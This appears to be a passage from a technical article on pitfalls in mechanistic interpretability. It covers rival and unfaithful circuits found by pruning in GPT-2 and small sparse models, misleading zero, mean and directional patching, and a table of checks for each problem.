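Most of these descriptions conflict, and choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one. The number of explanations fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, up to four. A language model learns far more than four functions, so it might have fewer possible explanations, but nobody can check every circuit in one.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 on the task with John and Mary. They trained an on/off switch for every connection between heads and feedforward blocks, then trained a second set of switches with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt.

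| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 connections. This overlap is small, but it is about twice the roughly 46 connections that two random sets of these sizes would share.

Chen and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their claim that both circuits are active in the intact model, unlike backups that start working only after damage. Removing circuit A leaves about 93% of circuit B in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing. Circuit B evidently works when nearly everything else is off, but not when the rest of the model is running without A. The results therefore show that either set of connections can produce the right answer, but not that the intact model uses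 both.

Their test was also lenient, because it only required the right name to score higher than the other one. Fewer alternative circuits would pass if each had to match the model's logit difference on every prompt. When they used a different search method and required circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, the circuits from repeated runs overlapped more than when they trained only for the right answer.

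If the goal is only to predict or control the model, it may not matter that several circuits pass, because any circuit that does so reliably will work. But a researcher who claims to have found *the* mechanism needs a further test that gives different results for the candidate circuits.

### Faithful circuits that misdescribe the model

A circuit can give the right answer by a method that the intact model does not use. Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that ranked the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input through the first feedforward block to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of the two that lower the model's preference for the right name.

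This is probably because the circuit cuts off the input to the head's queries and keys, so the head attends equally to every token. In the intact model, it attends mainly to the right name and lowers that name's logit. With its attention spread evenly, it should lower the repeated name's logit more, because that name appears twice, so a head that hurts the intact model's performance would help the circuit succeed.

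*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post from February 2026, reports similar problems with the method that Gao and colleagues used to extract circuits. That method learns which nodes to remove by minimising the error on the task and the number of nodes left. Experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but several tests suggested that the circuits did not work the way the models did.

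One test used pruning to look for a circuit that completes sentences like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one, a nonsensical task that the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes. Removing nodes can therefore create a behaviour as well as isolate one.

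Some nodes also played different roles in a circuit than in the intact model. In a circuit for choosing "him" or "her", one node was negative for female names, but in the intact model it was positive for male names. In a circuit for "he" and "she", a head that normally attended to the name attended equally to every token.

The clearest failure was on new inputs. In sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right pronoun matches the first name. The training prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so choosing the opposite of the second name's gender worked equally well. On prompts with two names of the same gender, the model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits chose the wrong one, which means they had learned the rule based on the second name. Across 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, circuits that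 did equally well on the training prompts behaved very differently on the new ones.

These results are strong evidence against treating a small circuit as an explanation, but they don't refute everything that Gao and colleagues reported. The author set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to averages, which the author thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also warned that ablating to averages is an imperfect test. Their account of bracket counting has independent support because it predicted mistakes in the unpruned model.

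A commenter on the post, apparently one of the original researchers, called the evidence that nodes change behaviour "very crisp". The commenter added that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their experiments, the opposite of the post's result.

Another commenter suspected, but had not checked, that recent work on neuron circuits has a similar problem, where the effects of many ablated nodes cancel. For example, if three neurons contribute +3, +4 and −4 to a logit difference of 3, keeping only the first gives a faithfulness of 1, even though the other two have larger effects. Restoring the third as well lowers the logit difference to −1.

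This is less likely with rankings like the one Arora and colleagues used, because they score each neuron separately instead of searching for a combination that gives the right total. But the test prompts used the same templates as the training prompts, so a circuit that relied on a shortcut within a template could still have passed.

### Activations that the model never produces

Exact patching measures what happens after an intervention, but the intervention may put the model in a state that never occurs otherwise. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes a case in which replacing an attention head's output with zero or with its average led to opposite conclusions about whether the head drives a particular learned feature. The post attributes the disagreement to the zero replacement, since no head output exactly zero during training. For another feature, both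 replacements caused a fall of about 30%, so that result is more credible.

Using activations from real prompts reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose neurons A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A − B), which is 0 on both prompts. Patching only B's counterfactual value into the clean run sets A − B to 1 and switches the later neuron on. If this lowers the logit difference by 2, B's measured effect comes through a path that is inactive on both prompts. Patching A and B together would leave the later neuron off.

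Makelov and colleagues (2023) raised a related problem for patching a *direction*, a weighted combination of several activations. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary of the dispute, such patches can activate dormant pathways, and the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism.

| | P | Q | Effect on the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
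| Counterfactual prompt, with P + Q set to its clean value | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2 |

In this example, activation P differs between the prompts but does not affect the output, while activation Q contributes 4 × Q to the logit difference but is 0 in ordinary runs. Patching either one alone does nothing. Patching along the direction P + Q changes both by the same amount, so Q becomes nonzero and changes the logit difference. The combined direction therefore seems to carry the information that determines the answer, although neither activation does so in an ordinary run.

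Wu and colleagues (2024) replied in part that an explanation found by their method still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but a weaker one for a claim about how the unpatched model works, because an artificial route can also provide reliable control.

This version of the problem can't occur when a researcher patches a single feedforward neuron, because the patch changes only that neuron and uses a value it took on a real prompt. Attention neurons are more susceptible because, by the rotation argument, one of a head's value coordinates can be a mixture like P + Q. If a head's two coordinates were (P + Q)/√2 and (P − Q)/√2, their direct contributions on the clean prompt would be +2 and −2, so both neurons would look important even though their contributions cancel.

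### Checks for each problem

| Problem | Check | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Run the same ranking with random weights or shuffled answers | The top neurons have similar effects |
| Unstable ranking | Resample the prompts at least 100 times, and vary the settings and replacement values | Different neurons reach the top |
| Lack of specificity | Ablate the neurons on other tasks, and ablate other tasks' neurons on this one | The damage is about equal |
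| Rival circuits | Search again with a penalty for reusing the same nodes, then find prompts on which the circuits disagree | The rival predicts the full model as well or better |
| Misdescription | Compare each node's activations inside the circuit and in the intact model, and switch omitted nodes back on | Nodes change roles, or the circuit stops working |
| Unnatural activations | Compare later activations after a patch with those on ordinary text, and patch related neurons together | The effect depends on activations that ordinary text never produces |

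Random baselines can take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 random runs are enough for a test at the 5% level, because a real result that beats all of them has a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8 for resampled circuits.

A commenter on *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* recommends using an optimiser to find which omitted nodes break a circuit when switched back on. The optimiser should select one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts, because if it selects a set for each prompt, it can exploit random noise in that prompt and break even a faithful circuit.

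Testing a prediction on the unmodified model avoids the problems that ablation creates. For subject-verb agreement, a researcher could use the neurons' proposed roles to predict which new sentences will make the model choose the wrong verb, then run the model on those sentences to check the prediction.
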